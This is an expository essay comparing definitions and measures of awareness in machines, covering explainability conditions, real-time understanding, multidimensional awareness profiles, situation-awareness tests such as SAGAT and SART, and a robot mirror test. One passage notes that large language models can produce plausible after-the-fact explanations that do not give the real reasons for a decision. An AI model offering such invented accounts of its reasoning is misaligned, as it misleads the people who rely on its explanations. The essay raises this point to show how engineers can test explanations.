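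Suppose two drones run the same navigation software, but only one records the readings that led to each turn. They fly identical routes and avoid the same pillars. Under the six conditions, only the drone with the record can be aware of the pillars, even though both drones use the same information to steer.

Abbo and colleagues could use Carnap's criteria to defend the explainability requirement better. They could present it as a deliberate departure from the everyday meaning of awareness, like the biologists' decision to stop counting whales as fish. They would then have to show that the change is fruitful, for instance that engineers who require explanations build safer kiosks. The requirement would be a choice about which machines to build, and critics could accept it for hospitals but reject it for racing drones.

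The condition at least rules out invented explanations. An explanation can take any form, such as English or a diagram, but it has to give the real reasons for the decision. Abbo and colleagues warn that large language models can easily produce a plausible account afterwards, which does not improve safety. An engineer could test an explanation by changing the supposed reason. If the kiosk reports that it reworded a question because the patient paused for 20 seconds, the engineer can replay the recording without the pause. If the kiosk still rewords the question, the pause was probably not the reason.

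### The restriction to embodied AI

Abbo and colleagues define awareness only for embodied AI, which can use a body to sense and explore its surroundings. They do not try to define it in people or animals, because they object to a unified definition.

However, none of the six conditions mentions a body. A chatbot that helps patients by text could have access to their messages, concentrate on the important ones, combine them into a model of the problem, change its advice, remain consistent and show which messages it relied on. It might meet every condition and still fall outside the definition's scope because it has no body. Even the kiosk that Abbo and colleagues use to introduce the subject is a borderline case of embodiment, because it cannot move.

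The restriction to embodied machines also limits comparison. The definition does not apply to the image classifier, which has no body, so it does not show that the classifier is less aware than the drone. Similarly, the astronomers' definition of a planet covers only objects orbiting the Sun, but this does not make a world orbiting another star less of a planet than Mars. A buyer who wants to compare the drone and the classifier needs either a broader definition or an argument for applying the six conditions to machines without bodies.

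### Awareness as real-time understanding

Sanz and colleagues define awareness as "real-time understanding of sensory flows", and each word rests on a series of more basic terms. The drone's encounter with the pillar shows how these fit together:

1. Sensing: the drone gets information from an object, in this case a set of distance readings from the pillar.
2. Perceiving: it integrates the readings into a model of the object by means of a "modelet", a partial model. Here the modelet might represent the pillar's position and width.
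3. Modelling: a model is an integrated set of modelets that the drone can act on, such as a map of the whole storeroom.
4. Inferring: an "engine", meaning a set of operations on the model, lets the drone draw conclusions. It might infer that the gap beside the pillar is 80 cm wide. The inference is valid if the real gap matches.
5. Understanding: the drone understands the pillar when it can "exert" the modelet, which means making valid inferences from it.
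6. Awareness: the drone is aware when it achieves this understanding in real time, as the readings arrive.

Sanz and colleagues also distinguish kinds of understanding by what the machine infers. The drone understands the pillar's structure if it can infer the pillar's shape, and the pillar's behaviour if it can infer that the pillar will stay where it is. It has mission understanding if it can also infer that the pillar blocks the way to a shelf the drone has to inspect. Self-awareness is the same process applied to information from inside the machine, such as the temperature of a motor.

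Under this definition, awareness requires correct inferences. If a mirror makes the storeroom look twice as long as it is, the drone may build a detailed map that includes space that isn't there. Its inferences about that space are wrong, so it does not understand what is in front of it, however much data it has processed.

Awareness also depends on whether the system processes information fast enough for its task. Suppose the drone needs half a second to update its map and first detects the pillar from two metres away. At one metre per second, it would take two seconds to hit the pillar, which leaves enough time for the update. At ten metres per second, it would hit the pillar in a fifth of a second, before the update finished. The same software would make the drone aware of the pillar in slow flight but not in fast flight.

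The definition looks simpler than a list of six conditions, but a reader has to learn its vocabulary before applying it. Sanz and colleagues hope that a theory, unlike a list, would explain how sensing leads to understanding, so that engineers could predict before building them which designs would produce awareness.

### Endsley's and Dehaene's levels

Sanz and colleagues extend Mica Endsley's older engineering definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection into the near future. A drone working at all three levels might detect a forklift, recognise that it is heading towards the drone's route, and predict where it will be in two seconds. Sanz and colleagues apply the idea to the machine itself and to its relation to its surroundings during a mission.

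Stanislas Dehaene divides consciousness differently, into two levels called global availability and self-monitoring. The drone has global availability for the forklift's position if that position is available to its route planner, memory and radio. It has a form of self-monitoring if it also estimates how likely it is to be wrong about its own position. According to Abbo and colleagues, Dehaene and his co-authors hold that a machine with both would behave as though it were conscious.

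Endsley's levels form a rough order, because predicting the forklift's path normally requires noticing the forklift. An engineer could therefore rank a drone that predicts the path above one that only detects the forklift. Dehaene's levels do not provide such a ranking, since a system can have either without the other. For example, they do not rank a drone that shares all its information among its components but never checks whether it is reliable against one that detects that its camera is unreliable but cannot send this warning to its route planner.

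Endsley's levels are also coarse. Two drones that both predict the forklift's path reach level 3, even if one looks two seconds ahead and the other ten. Some specialists doubt that the concept of situation awareness is clear enough. *AI Awareness* cites a paper by Sarter and Woods whose title calls it "a critical but ill-defined phenomenon". Researchers have still developed tests for it in people, which gives it an advantage over the newer definitions.

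### Machines on which the definitions disagree

According to Sanz and colleagues, the drone without a record of its decisions is aware if it makes valid inferences about the pillar quickly enough to avoid it. Abbo and colleagues would not call it aware, because it cannot justify its turns. Endsley's levels do not require a justification either, so applying them here would lead to the same conclusion as Sanz and colleagues' definition.

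A mistaken kiosk can produce the opposite result. Suppose a patient laughs whenever she is nervous, and the kiosk infers that she is enjoying herself. It concentrates on her, combines her laughter with her quick replies, responds cheerfully each time, and can show the recordings on which it based its responses. It arguably meets all six conditions for awareness of her mood. But its inference is false, so by Sanz's definition it doesn't understand her mood and cannot be aware of it. Abbo and colleagues might reply that it has not "successfully" integrated the information, but they would then need to add that a successful model is an accurate one.

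In Carnap's view neither group has to be wrong. A hospital that must account for every decision has reason to prefer the six conditions, while the maker of a racing drone may care only about fast and accurate inference.

### From a definition to a measure

An engineer can accept a definition of awareness and still be unable to score a machine by it. She may have no test for one of the conditions, no threshold for passing that test, or no way to express degrees of awareness.

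Coherence is an example of a condition without a test. Abbo and colleagues expect a machine to respond consistently in similar situations, but they give no rule for deciding which situations are similar. If the kiosk rewords a question for one silent patient and calls a nurse for another, it may be inconsistent, or it may have detected that the second patient was pale. Two testers could score the same recordings differently. Sanz and colleagues similarly leave the tester to decide which inferences about the pillar the drone should be able to make.

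A definition can give us a test for awareness without setting a threshold for passing it. If testers check the drone's explanations of 100 turns and find that 90 give the real reason, they can't tell whether the drone passes, because Abbo and colleagues do not specify how many are enough. Sanz and colleagues' definition has the same problem with the thermostat, which senses the temperature, represents it and validly infers in real time that the room is too cold. Whether the thermostat is aware depends on how much structure a representation needs to count as a model, and Sanz and colleagues do not set a minimum.

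A threshold still doesn't let us measure degrees of awareness. The astronomers' definition separates planets from other objects, but we can't use it to show that Jupiter is more of a planet than Mercury. Similarly, the six conditions sort machines into those that are aware of X and those that are not. This makes awareness a concept like "warm". Carnap observed that sciences often move from such a concept to a comparison such as "warmer than", and then to a temperature in degrees.

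Suppose engineers did agree on tests and scored each machine from 0 to 100 on each condition, with a pass mark of 80. The kiosk scores 80 on all six. The drone scores 95 on five of them and 75 on explainability. By the definition, the kiosk is aware of its patient's confusion and the drone is not aware of the pillar, even though the drone scored higher on five of the six conditions. If the engineers averaged the scores instead, the drone would have about 92 and the kiosk 80. If they took each machine's lowest score, the kiosk would score higher, with 80 to the drone's 75. Abbo and colleagues write that all six conditions are equally important, but averaging and taking the lowest score both treat the conditions equally, so this does not settle which method to use.

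Averaging the scores is also a problem because the conditions depend on one another. Abbo and colleagues treat access as the foundation of the rest, and note that coherence and explainability both require access to memory. If someone covers the kiosk's camera, its scores for access, integration and action may all fall, so averaging the six scores could count one fault three times.

The two machines are also aware of different things. Even if both scored 80 on every condition, one machine's scores would describe awareness of a patient's confusion and the other's would describe awareness of a pillar. Specifying X makes each claim clearer, but it also shows how much we leave out when we say only that one machine is more aware than another.

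### Evidence and later work

Abbo and colleagues acknowledge "limited empirical evidence" for their definition and call for studies to validate and refine it. Experiments could show whether the definition is fruitful, though no experiment could prove a definition correct. For example, engineers could disable the kiosk's attention mechanism and see whether patients took longer to check in.

Some of the same researchers have since studied a narrower idea, value awareness, which Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) define in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* as the capability to understand human preferences and give them priority in decisions. Seventeen people chose keywords for images with two Furhat robots present, which are humanoid heads with projected faces. The robots differed only in how they described certain pictures. Shown a parent hugging a child, the "value-aware" robot talked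 about parenthood and how wonderful it is to have someone take care of you, while the other said it liked the pastel colours.

Participants could tell which robot was supposed to be value-aware. They looked at it more and rated it as more loyal, but their choices showed no clear preference for its advice. When both robots disagreed with them, participants gave in about a quarter of the time. The sample was small and came from a single university building. More importantly for the definition, the experimenters had written the robots' lines in advance, so neither robot needed to understand anyone's preferences. Pusceddu and colleagues learned how people respond to a robot that seems aware of values, not whether a robot that meets the six conditions works better.

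Sanz and colleagues describe their definition as an "initial conceptual seed" for a future theory. They want the theory to make predictions that experiments could disprove, and suggest that robots' performance in real settings could provide the evidence. They also plan to express it in formal logic, which should make its terms more exact.

Part of this work belongs to CoreSense, a European project on robots that understand their surroundings. *CoreSense*, a report in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, covers October 2023 to March 2025. It mentions an initial formal definition of understanding but adds that it is too early to talk about results with immediate impact. The project's outputs on CORDIS include a formalised theory of awareness, and the team plans to release a revised version in the project's 48th month.

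The CoreSense team plans to test its ideas on manufacturing robots, inspection drones and social robots, and has chosen performance measures for each. Better performance would be encouraging, but it could also come from better sensors or faster software. To show that the theory explains an improvement, the team would have to compare robots that differ only in the kind of understanding the theory describes.

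## Defining awareness as a profile of abilities

The six conditions of Abbo and colleagues separate machines that are aware of something from machines that are not, but they don't help a buyer rank machines. In January 2026, Meertens and colleagues proposed a definition that allows for degrees. They define awareness as a system's capabilities to process, store, retrieve and use information "in the service of goal-directed action". They want engineers to report it as an awareness profile, with a separate rating for each of several dimensions.

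The mapping drone has some awareness in this sense. It processes distance readings, stores them as a map, retrieves the map when it plans a route, and uses it to reach a shelf. It doesn't have to explain its turns or feel anything to meet this definition.

Meertens and colleagues distinguish two ways of understanding such a claim. On the capacity view, which they adopt, calling the drone aware describes what it can do across many situations. On the transient view, it describes the drone's state at a particular moment, such as using information about the pillar. A drone waiting on its charger could be aware in the first sense but not the second. A tester might find a momentary state in a single recording but needs many trials to establish a capacity.

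They also argue that engineers face a different question from biologists. A biologist tries to discover whether an octopus is conscious, whereas engineers build a machine to meet demands they have specified. The engineers can therefore ask what awareness the machine needs to do its job, which may be less than the most they could give it.

### Four demands on an evaluation

Meertens and colleagues want an evaluation that is fair to systems as different as a swarm and an image classifier, and they set four requirements for it.

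An evaluation should suit the domain in which the system works. Crows live in social groups and octopuses live mostly alone, so they need different information, and one fixed set of tests would suit one animal better than the other. A delivery swarm and a language model differ even more. Meertens and colleagues expect most of the systems that engineers evaluate in the near future to be specialised. They think this may be preferable, because specialised systems often use less energy and are easier to monitor.

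The evaluation should also have several dimensions. Researchers who study disorders of consciousness are increasingly moving away from ranking patients on a single scale, because patients differ in several respects. A machine can likewise have sophisticated awareness of one kind and almost none of another.

The approach should work at any scale. Testing each warehouse robot alone may miss what the robots can do together, while treating every collection of machines as one agent may hide differences between them. Meertens and colleagues do not try to settle the long philosophical dispute over when several things make up a single thing, but they ask testers not to assume that the individual robot is the right thing to test. Ten robots that each know one part of a warehouse might together know all of it, so the swarm could have a different profile from any one of its robots.

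Finally, the evaluation should predict how well a system performs particular tasks and describe its general abilities. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo argued that task-by-task evaluation is best for specialised systems and that only more general ones need tests of ability. Meertens and colleagues reply that many specialised systems already depend on general abilities, because their surroundings change. A delivery robot that passes its test in an empty corridor will later meet wet floors and people in a hurry, and its operator needs to know how it will handle them.

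Requiring domain sensitivity makes systems harder to compare. The more closely a test resembles the drone's own storeroom, the better it predicts how well the drone will work there, but the less it has in common with any test for a hospital kiosk. Meertens and colleagues try to solve this by varying the tasks from one system to another while keeping the abilities the same.

### Reliable success that is not a coincidence

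They define an ability as a lasting disposition to succeed. They distinguish the general ability to draw a house from the ability to draw one right now, which a good artist lacks when she has no pencil. They also adopt the philosophers Harding and Sharadin's definition that a machine-learning model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries".

Suppose a drone finds the right shelf in 19 of 20 trials in a bright storeroom, but in only 4 of 20 when the lights are dim. A single flight could mislead the tester. The drone might succeed once in dim light even though it usually fails there, or crash in the bright room because of a gust from an open door. The tester needs many trials under varied conditions to distinguish the drone's abilities from chance results.

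Success can also be reliable for the wrong reason. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on an old machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of each image, a classifier could learn to label nearly every scan correctly by detecting the mark. Its success would be a coincidence in the relevant sense, because it would not depend on recognising disease. The tester could expose this by removing the mark or using scans from another hospital.

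Meertens and colleagues use this account of ability to answer the objection that their definition counts a thermostat as aware, since a thermostat also uses information to reach a goal. They reply that the thermostat's success does not carry over to other conditions. If someone puts a hot lamp beside it, it switches off the heating even though the room is cold. A more elaborate controller might compare readings from several rooms and ignore one that disagrees with the rest.

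The reply works, but reliability and non-coincidence are not enough to support it. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating correctly thousands of times because it measures temperature, so its success is neither rare nor lucky. But it does not succeed across a wide enough range of conditions. Meertens and colleagues require an ability to generalise across "appropriate variations in context", and the verdict depends on who decides which variations are appropriate. The thermostat fails if the tester includes lamps and open windows, but does very well if she includes only the ordinary room it was designed for, as the demand for domain sensitivity might suggest. The proposal gives a good reason to rate the thermostat below the elaborate controller, but it does not specify the point at which awareness begins.

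### Five dimensions and the steps to a rating

Meertens and colleagues suggest five dimensions for machines with bodies. The last column of the table gives invented examples from the warehouse.

| Dimension | What the information concerns | Abilities | What a swarm might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Distance, direction and position | Navigation, mapping, tracking | Find a box that someone has moved |
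| Temporal | Duration, order and change | Prediction, sequencing, coordination in time | Send two robots to reach a heavy box at the same moment |
| Self-awareness | The system's own physical state | Sensing its position, recognising faults | Notice that a robot's wheel is slipping |
| Metacognitive | The system's own processing | Judging confidence, changing strategy, seeking more information | Check a label again when unsure of it |
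| Agentive | Possible actions, given the surroundings, the system itself and other agents | Recognising what it can do, coordinating, adapting its movements | Push a box that is too heavy to lift |

They chose dimensions that come in degrees, differ enough to be rated separately and help explain differences between systems. The dimensions may still overlap. Tracking a moving object usually takes both spatial and temporal information, although engineers can train a neural network to detect how long something lasts without giving it any spatial input. Psychologists who study perception call dimensions separable if people can judge them independently, like colour and shape, and integral if they always come together, like hue and saturation. If two dimensions of awareness turned out to be integral, engineers would learn something about how the abilities depend on each other, but they would have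 to avoid counting the same success twice.

To rate a swarm for self-awareness, a tester could go through four steps:

1. Choose the dimension, in this case self-awareness.
2. Choose an ability that belongs to it, such as recognising faults.
3. Design several tasks that call for the ability. The tester might loosen a wheel, cover a sensor or let a battery run down, and repeat each trial on different floors and with different loads.
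4. Score the results by metrics such as reliability (how consistent the swarm is from trial to trial), robustness (how well it copes with disturbance) and flexibility (how well it handles new conditions).

The trials in the third step are invented, but Meertens and colleagues call for several tasks per ability and name these three metrics as examples. They deliberately leave open which tasks and metrics to use for a given system, because a surgical assistant and a companion robot need different ones. They call their proposal "conceptual scaffolding" that other researchers can adapt. This is reasonable at an early stage, but it means two laboratories could follow the proposal faithfully and give the same robot different ratings.

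The list of dimensions is also provisional and has already changed. All three authors take part in the EMERGE project. In an account of the project, *EMERGE*, Bacciu, Ambriola and colleagues (2024) gave bodily, spatial, temporal and situational awareness as examples. By March 2025 the project had settled on the present five, according to CORDIS's *Emergent awareness from minimal collectives*. The descriptions of the dimensions still vary. Meertens and colleagues discuss the ability to follow other agents' mental states under metacognitive awareness. *Can awareness be fairly evaluated across artificial systems?*, a 2026 conference abstract presenting the same proposal, limits metacognitive awareness to a system's own processing and connects agentive awareness with goals and intentions. A kiosk that recognises a patient's confusion would therefore earn a higher metacognitive rating under the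 first description but not the second. Anyone who publishes a profile has to say which description it follows.

### The warehouse experiment

The proposal grew out of an experiment with a robot swarm. Lee, Meertens and colleagues (2025) presented the experiment in *A Framework for the Examination of Awareness in Artificial Systems*, at a conference on biologically inspired machines. The robots worked on intralogistics, the movement of goods within a site such as a warehouse. *Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms* (Jones and Hauert, 2024) describes how such a swarm might serve a customer who wants to store something. Any robot within Bluetooth range would respond to the request, provide a carrier, and take it away with the item.

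Engineers can score this kind of work in several ways. In a similar simulated task from *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023), for example, robots without a map search a space ten metres square for items that users request. The swarm's score is the number of correct deliveries in 500 seconds.

Lee and colleagues gave the robots two levels of spatial awareness and two of bodily awareness, a minimal form of self-awareness, which makes four combinations:

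| | Detects faults | Diagnoses faults |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the quadrant** | Least information | More about its body |
| **Knows the exact location** | More about boxes | Most information |

The swarm with the most information was not the most efficient. Meertens and colleagues, who summarise the result, do not report which combination was most efficient or how large the difference was, so the cause is unclear from their summary. Robots that know exactly where a box is may all take the shortest route and block each other, or diagnosing a fault may take time that a robot could spend carrying boxes. An engineer would change the traffic rules in the first case and postpone diagnosis until the end of a shift in the second.

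The result does show that more information need not mean better performance. This causes trouble for another way of measuring awareness. Bacciu and colleagues hold that nobody can measure awareness directly, and propose to measure it by the change in performance when a system gains an awareness capacity:

ΔP = P(with the capacity) − P(without it)

It makes more sense to treat ΔP as a measure of how useful a capacity is for a particular task than as a measure of awareness. Suppose a swarm delivers 50 boxes an hour when its robots can only detect faults, and 45 when they can also diagnose them. Then ΔP is −5. If ΔP measured awareness, the robots would count as less aware after gaining the ability to diagnose their own faults.

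Lee and colleagues could use performance in this way because they assumed that the swarm was aware. Meertens and colleagues want to establish whether a system is aware, so they need to test the abilities separately from their effect on deliveries. A profile can still predict performance, as their fourth demand requires, but engineers have to base the prediction on experience with similar profiles and tasks. They cannot assume that the swarm with the highest ratings will deliver the most boxes.

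### Which profiles have an order

Suppose three robots have the following ratings, where a higher number means more awareness.

| Robot | Spatial | Bodily |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

A is at least as high as B on both dimensions and higher on one, so we can call A more aware than B overall. But A is ahead of C on spatial awareness and behind it on bodily awareness, so we can't rank A and C overall. The same is true of B and C. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked.

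A buyer who wants a complete ranking can combine the ratings with weights, as in the likeness scores for the rescue robot and the care robot. With equal weights, A scores 2.5 and C scores 2.0. If spatial awareness has a weight of 0.2 and bodily awareness 0.8, C scores 2.6 and A scores 2.2. More generally, if w is the weight of spatial awareness and 1 − w is the weight of bodily awareness, then

A = 3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w

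C = w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

A and C score the same when w, the weight on spatial awareness, is one third. A scores higher than C when w is above one third and lower when it is below. B scores 2.0 whatever the weights, so A scores higher than B whenever w is above zero.

Renumbering the grades also doesn't change the order of A and B. If the testers relabelled the top bodily grade as 5 instead of 3, C's average with equal weights would rise from 2.0 to 3.0 and overtake A's, though no robot had changed. A would still be at least as high as B on both dimensions. A partial order requires only that people agree which of two grades is higher on each dimension, whereas a weighted average also requires the steps between grades to mean the same thing.

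The price is that the partial order often gives no answer, and more dimensions make this worse. Suppose two machines never tie, and each is equally likely to be ahead on any dimension, independently of the others. With k dimensions, the probability that one machine is ahead on all of them is

2 × (½)ᵏ

If two machines are equally likely to lead on each dimension, and the dimensions are independent, the chance that one machine leads on all of them is one half for two dimensions and one sixteenth for five. Real dimensions may not be independent. If machines that did well on one dimension tended to do well on the rest, more pairs could be ranked. Specialised machines, however, are likely to do well on some dimensions and badly on others, which would leave fewer pairs that can be ranked. A buyer who compares a mapping drone with a hospital kiosk on all five dimensions should expect to learn where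 each is stronger, but should not expect the comparison to show which is more aware.

Bacciu and colleagues write that two agents can be comparable in "quantity of awareness" while each does better on different dimensions. This is true only after someone chooses how to add the dimensions together. A and C would have the same quantity only at w = ⅓.

Combining results into a rating for one dimension also requires a choice of weights. Spatial awareness covers navigation, mapping and tracking, and testers may score each of these for reliability, robustness and flexibility. Suppose one drone maps a familiar room correctly in 95 of 100 trials but a new room in only 40, while a second drone manages 75 in both. The first is more reliable in the familiar room, but the second is more flexible. To give each drone a single spatial rating, the tester has to decide how much weight to give flexibility.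 A profile that keeps the five dimensions apart therefore still depends on a choice of weights, unless it also reports the separate results within each dimension.

### Four kinds of comparison

Meertens and colleagues describe four uses for profiles, in order of increasing difficulty.

An engineer can compare configurations of one system by switching abilities on and off, as with Lee's four swarms. If more detailed information earns a higher rating, the swarm with both exact locations and diagnosis ranks above the other three, and the swarm with neither ranks below them. The remaining two can't be ranked overall against each other, because one has more detailed information about boxes and the other has more about itself. An engineer who only wants the most efficient swarm can count deliveries instead.

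Testers can also use profiles to compare systems with similar architectures, even if the systems work in different places. Two drones might run the same mapping software, one in a warehouse and the other in an orchard. The tester could use rows of trees instead of shelves and keep the rest of the test the same. She would still need to check that branches moving in the wind did not make the orchard harder to map.

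The third use is to compare dissimilar systems. Meertens and colleagues illustrate it with profiles of a delivery swarm, an agricultural gripper and a neural network that classifies medical images. These are hypothetical examples of what a result might look like. Nobody tested the systems to produce the profiles, so they are not evidence that one scale fits all three.

To get real profiles, a tester would have to adapt each task to the machine while keeping what Meertens and colleagues call its "underlying functional principle". One task they use as a model is the detour task from animal psychology, in which an animal must go around a barrier to reach something it wants. A tester could block the aisle between the swarm and a box, or put a branch in front of a fruit the gripper has to reach. Both machines would have to give up the direct route and find another, so both versions seem to keep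 the principle.

The task is harder to adapt to the classifier, which does not navigate. The tester might have it identify a tumour partly hidden by a rib. This also involves an obstacle, but the classifier only has to recognise a partly visible object, whereas the swarm has to move away from its goal to reach it. If both succeeded in 80% of trials, entering the same number for each under "spatial awareness" would hide that they had done different things.

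Even the swarm and the gripper may solve their tasks by different means. The tester could check by making both tasks harder in the same way, for example by hiding the goal once the machine starts to move. If both machines rely on a stored model of the space, they should still find their way, and damaging that model should make both fail. If the gripper instead tries every angle until it touches fruit, neither change will affect it, and its success would be evidence of persistence rather than of the ability the swarm has. Without evidence that both machines use the same ability, the adapted tasks may lack measurement invariance.

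A profile also needs a way to show that a test does not apply. The classifier has no limbs, so a tester cannot check whether it notices a loose joint. Giving it 0 for bodily awareness would rank it below a robot that scored 1 by failing every trial, even though the classifier never took the test. Leaving the rating blank is more accurate, but then the classifier cannot be ranked against any machine with a body, even one that scores higher on every other dimension.

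The fourth use is to compare machines with people and other animals. Meertens and colleagues leave open how to make this comparison, which would bring back the debates about consciousness they wanted to avoid.

### Profiles of consciousness

In *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, Evers and colleagues also use a profile, but they do not try to avoid those debates. They treat consciousness as a composite with many dimensions, and awareness as one of its components. Some dimensions concern content, such as the richness of the senses and the comprehension of meaning. Others concern functions, such as vigilance and awareness of one's own thinking.

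They give speculative profiles of a human and an AI system as an example. The person might be more advanced in comprehension and the machine in vigilance, and some animals or machines might have a dimension that people lack, such as echolocation. They would call such profiles "differently shaped", not higher or lower. That is right for profiles like those of robots A and C, but if one system were ahead on every dimension, its profile would also be higher.

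Evers and colleagues set a stricter condition for awareness than Meertens and colleagues do, because they require a system to use information intentionally. They discuss a robot that can choose its actions in two ways. It can use a model to predict their long-term effects, which is flexible but takes a lot of computing, or it can use a model-free method, which takes less computing but is less flexible. A controller switches between the two to save computing. Evers and colleagues think this robot may have an important dimension of awareness, because it selects information that helps it reach its goals. But its designers set those goals, and nothing indicates that it acts on an internal drive, so they do not call its behaviour intentional. Meertens and colleagues would call the robot aware if it succeeded reliably across varied conditions, whoever had chosen its goals.

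A low rating also means different things in the two accounts. According to Evers and colleagues, we may conclude that an AI system has some consciousness if it scores above zero on any dimension, though they leave the benchmarks and thresholds for later work. The two charts might look the same, but a spatial rating of 1 would be a claim about consciousness in their scheme and a modest engineering result in the other.

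This rule is hard to reconcile with Evers and colleagues' own warning against what they call the analytical fallacy, which is claiming an empirical discovery on the basis of a theory that lacks independent support. Their example is integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with the degree to which a system integrates information. A scientist who measures integration and announces that she has found consciousness has assumed what she needed to prove. Someone who measures vigilance in a machine and announces that it is slightly conscious could be making the same mistake, particularly as Evers and colleagues leave open whether their dimensions belong to consciousness or only to cognition. Meertens and colleagues avoid the problem because they define awareness as nothing more than having the abilities.

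### The charge of behaviourism

That advantage exposes the proposal to another objection, that it looks like behaviourism, which explains mental terms by behaviour and leaves out what happens inside. The proposal defines awareness only as a set of abilities, and testers judge abilities by what a machine does. Meertens and colleagues accept that they evaluate awareness mainly by observable behaviour, but describe this as a choice of method. Different systems may achieve the same ability by different mechanisms, so a test that required a particular mechanism could exclude a swarm because it was not built like a brain. They still expect engineers to study mechanisms when designing machines or switching abilities on and off.

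The reply is a convincing reason not to begin with a list of approved mechanisms, but it is less convincing if the tester wants to know what a machine will do in an untried situation. One kiosk might form a model of each patient, while another looks up the closest match among 10,000 recorded conversations. Both might do equally well on patients like those in the recordings and receive the same profile. They could perform differently with a patient who answers in two languages at once, and a careful tester would include such cases to measure flexibility. But she would think of them much sooner if she knew how the second kiosk worked.

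The warehouse experiment depended on the same kind of knowledge. Lee and colleagues included a step for the mechanisms behind each capacity, between choosing the capacity and designing the task. The scheme of dimensions, abilities and tasks has no such step. An engineer can leave mechanisms out of the definition of awareness and still record them beside the profile, so that a hospital choosing between the two kiosks can see that they got the same ratings in different ways.

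## When tests of awareness disagree

If two tests of awareness measure the same attribute, a system that does well on one should usually do well on the other. When the results disagree, the tests may rest on different definitions, as when one person weighs a parcel and another measures its length. Or one test may be noisy or biased, as when two people weigh the parcel and one scale reads two kilograms too high. Fixing the faulty test can resolve the second kind of disagreement but not the first.

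Researchers have not agreed on how to measure awareness. In 2025, the Workshop on Awareness in Learning Agents invited measures based on task performance, computation and behaviour (*ALA 2025*). Three fields already have competing tests: research on people who operate complex equipment, on robots that recognise themselves, and on whether language models can tell that they are being tested.

### What operators know and what they think they know

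Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, summarise situation awareness as "knowing what is going on" (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*). Two of the field's tests measure it in very different ways.

Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests people by interrupting their work. Suppose Ana supervises inspection drones in a simulated warehouse. The experimenter freezes the simulator at a moment Ana cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks her where the nearest forklift is, whether it threatens a drone and where it will be in ten seconds. These questions follow Endsley's three levels. Ana's score is the proportion of her answers that match the simulator's record.

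The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on Ana's own opinion. After the task she gives ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation (D), four concern the attention she could supply (S), and three concern her understanding (U). The score is

SART = U − (D − S)

The table shows invented results for Ana and a second operator, Ben.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT questions right, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |
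| Understanding (U) | 18 | 14 |
| Demand (D) | 6 | 15 |
| Supply of attention (S) | 18 | 20 |
| SART score | 30 | 19 |

Ben is more aware than Ana according to SAGAT but less aware according to SART. Ana missed two forklifts, but she rated her understanding highly because she did not know she had missed anything.

Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis combined the results of earlier studies to examine how objective and subjective measures of situation awareness diverge. We should expect much of that divergence, because SAGAT defines awareness as accurate knowledge of the situation, while SART defines it as a person's sense of having the situation under control. Both are worth knowing. If Ana is confident but wrong, she will not ask for help, and a supervisor could discover her mistaken confidence only by comparing the two scores.

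SART also has a problem that defining awareness differently does not excuse. Its formula subtracts demand, so a busier operator gets a lower score even if she knows just as much. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, asked people to operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. SART scores alone could not establish this, because rising demand would lower them even if the operators' knowledge stayed the same.

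SAGAT can be unfair too. Some operators do not memorise the position of every forklift because they can look at the screen when they need to. Once the experimenter blanks the screen, these operators appear unaware. This is an error if we define awareness to include information that operators can find in a second, but not if we define it as only what they remember.

Researchers could choose between the tests by finding out which one better predicts how well people do their jobs. Endsley reviewed evidence of this kind in a separate synthesis in 2019. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that she had used statistical significance to score and select the results. Suppose the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.2 and every study has 30 participants. A study of that size reaches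 the usual standard of significance only if it finds a correlation of at least 0.36, so anyone who counts only the significant results will report a correlation at least 1.8 times the real one. This criticism doesn't affect the finding that SAGAT and SART diverge, but it makes performance a less certain way to choose between them.

A later review of reviews, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), covers 14 reviews and more than 477 studies. It identifies 38 measurement tools, including self-ratings, observer ratings, questions asked during the task and physiological measures. Most have limited evidence behind them. SAGAT has some of the most extensive evidence of validity, though users have found it awkward to apply.

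Gonzalez and her co-workers considered SAGAT for a computer model that simulates a human operator. The method suits machines in one respect, because an engineer can freeze a program without erasing its memory. The engineer could stop the mapping drone in mid-flight and compare its map with the real storeroom. But the engineer could not use SART on the drone, which has no opinion of its own understanding to report, so the two tests cannot disagree about such machines.

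### Robots in front of mirrors

The mirror test is a famous test of self-recognition. In the original version, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body where the animal can see it only in a mirror. If the animal then touches the mark on its body, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Most children pass at around age two. Some primates, elephants and dolphins have also passed, as has, more controversially, a small fish called the cleaner wrasse.

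Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, built a robot that recognises itself in a mirror by movement and ignores appearance. They replaced the question "is this my body?" with "am I generating those effects in the world?" The robot, a TIAGo with a camera and a seven-jointed arm, works as follows:

1. Before it ever faces a mirror, a program learns how the camera image changes when the arm moves left or right. It can then estimate the probability p that a movement in the image matches the movement the arm is making.
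2. In front of the mirror, the robot waves. At first it cannot predict where its hand will appear, so the prediction error is large. For about ten seconds a neural network learns the relation between the joint angles and the position of the moving patch in the image.
3. The robot goes on waving and compares the predicted position with the observed one. Small errors raise the probability that it is looking at itself, and large ones lower it.

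For movement in one direction, and leaving out terms that do not depend on the error or the match, each new image adds this amount to a running total:

−½(e/σ)² + ln p

e is the prediction error, σ (sigma) is the size of error the robot normally expects, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the error is as large as expected and p is 0.9, the image adds −0.6. If the error is four times as large and p is 0.1, the image adds −10.3, which counts heavily against the hypothesis that the robot is watching itself.

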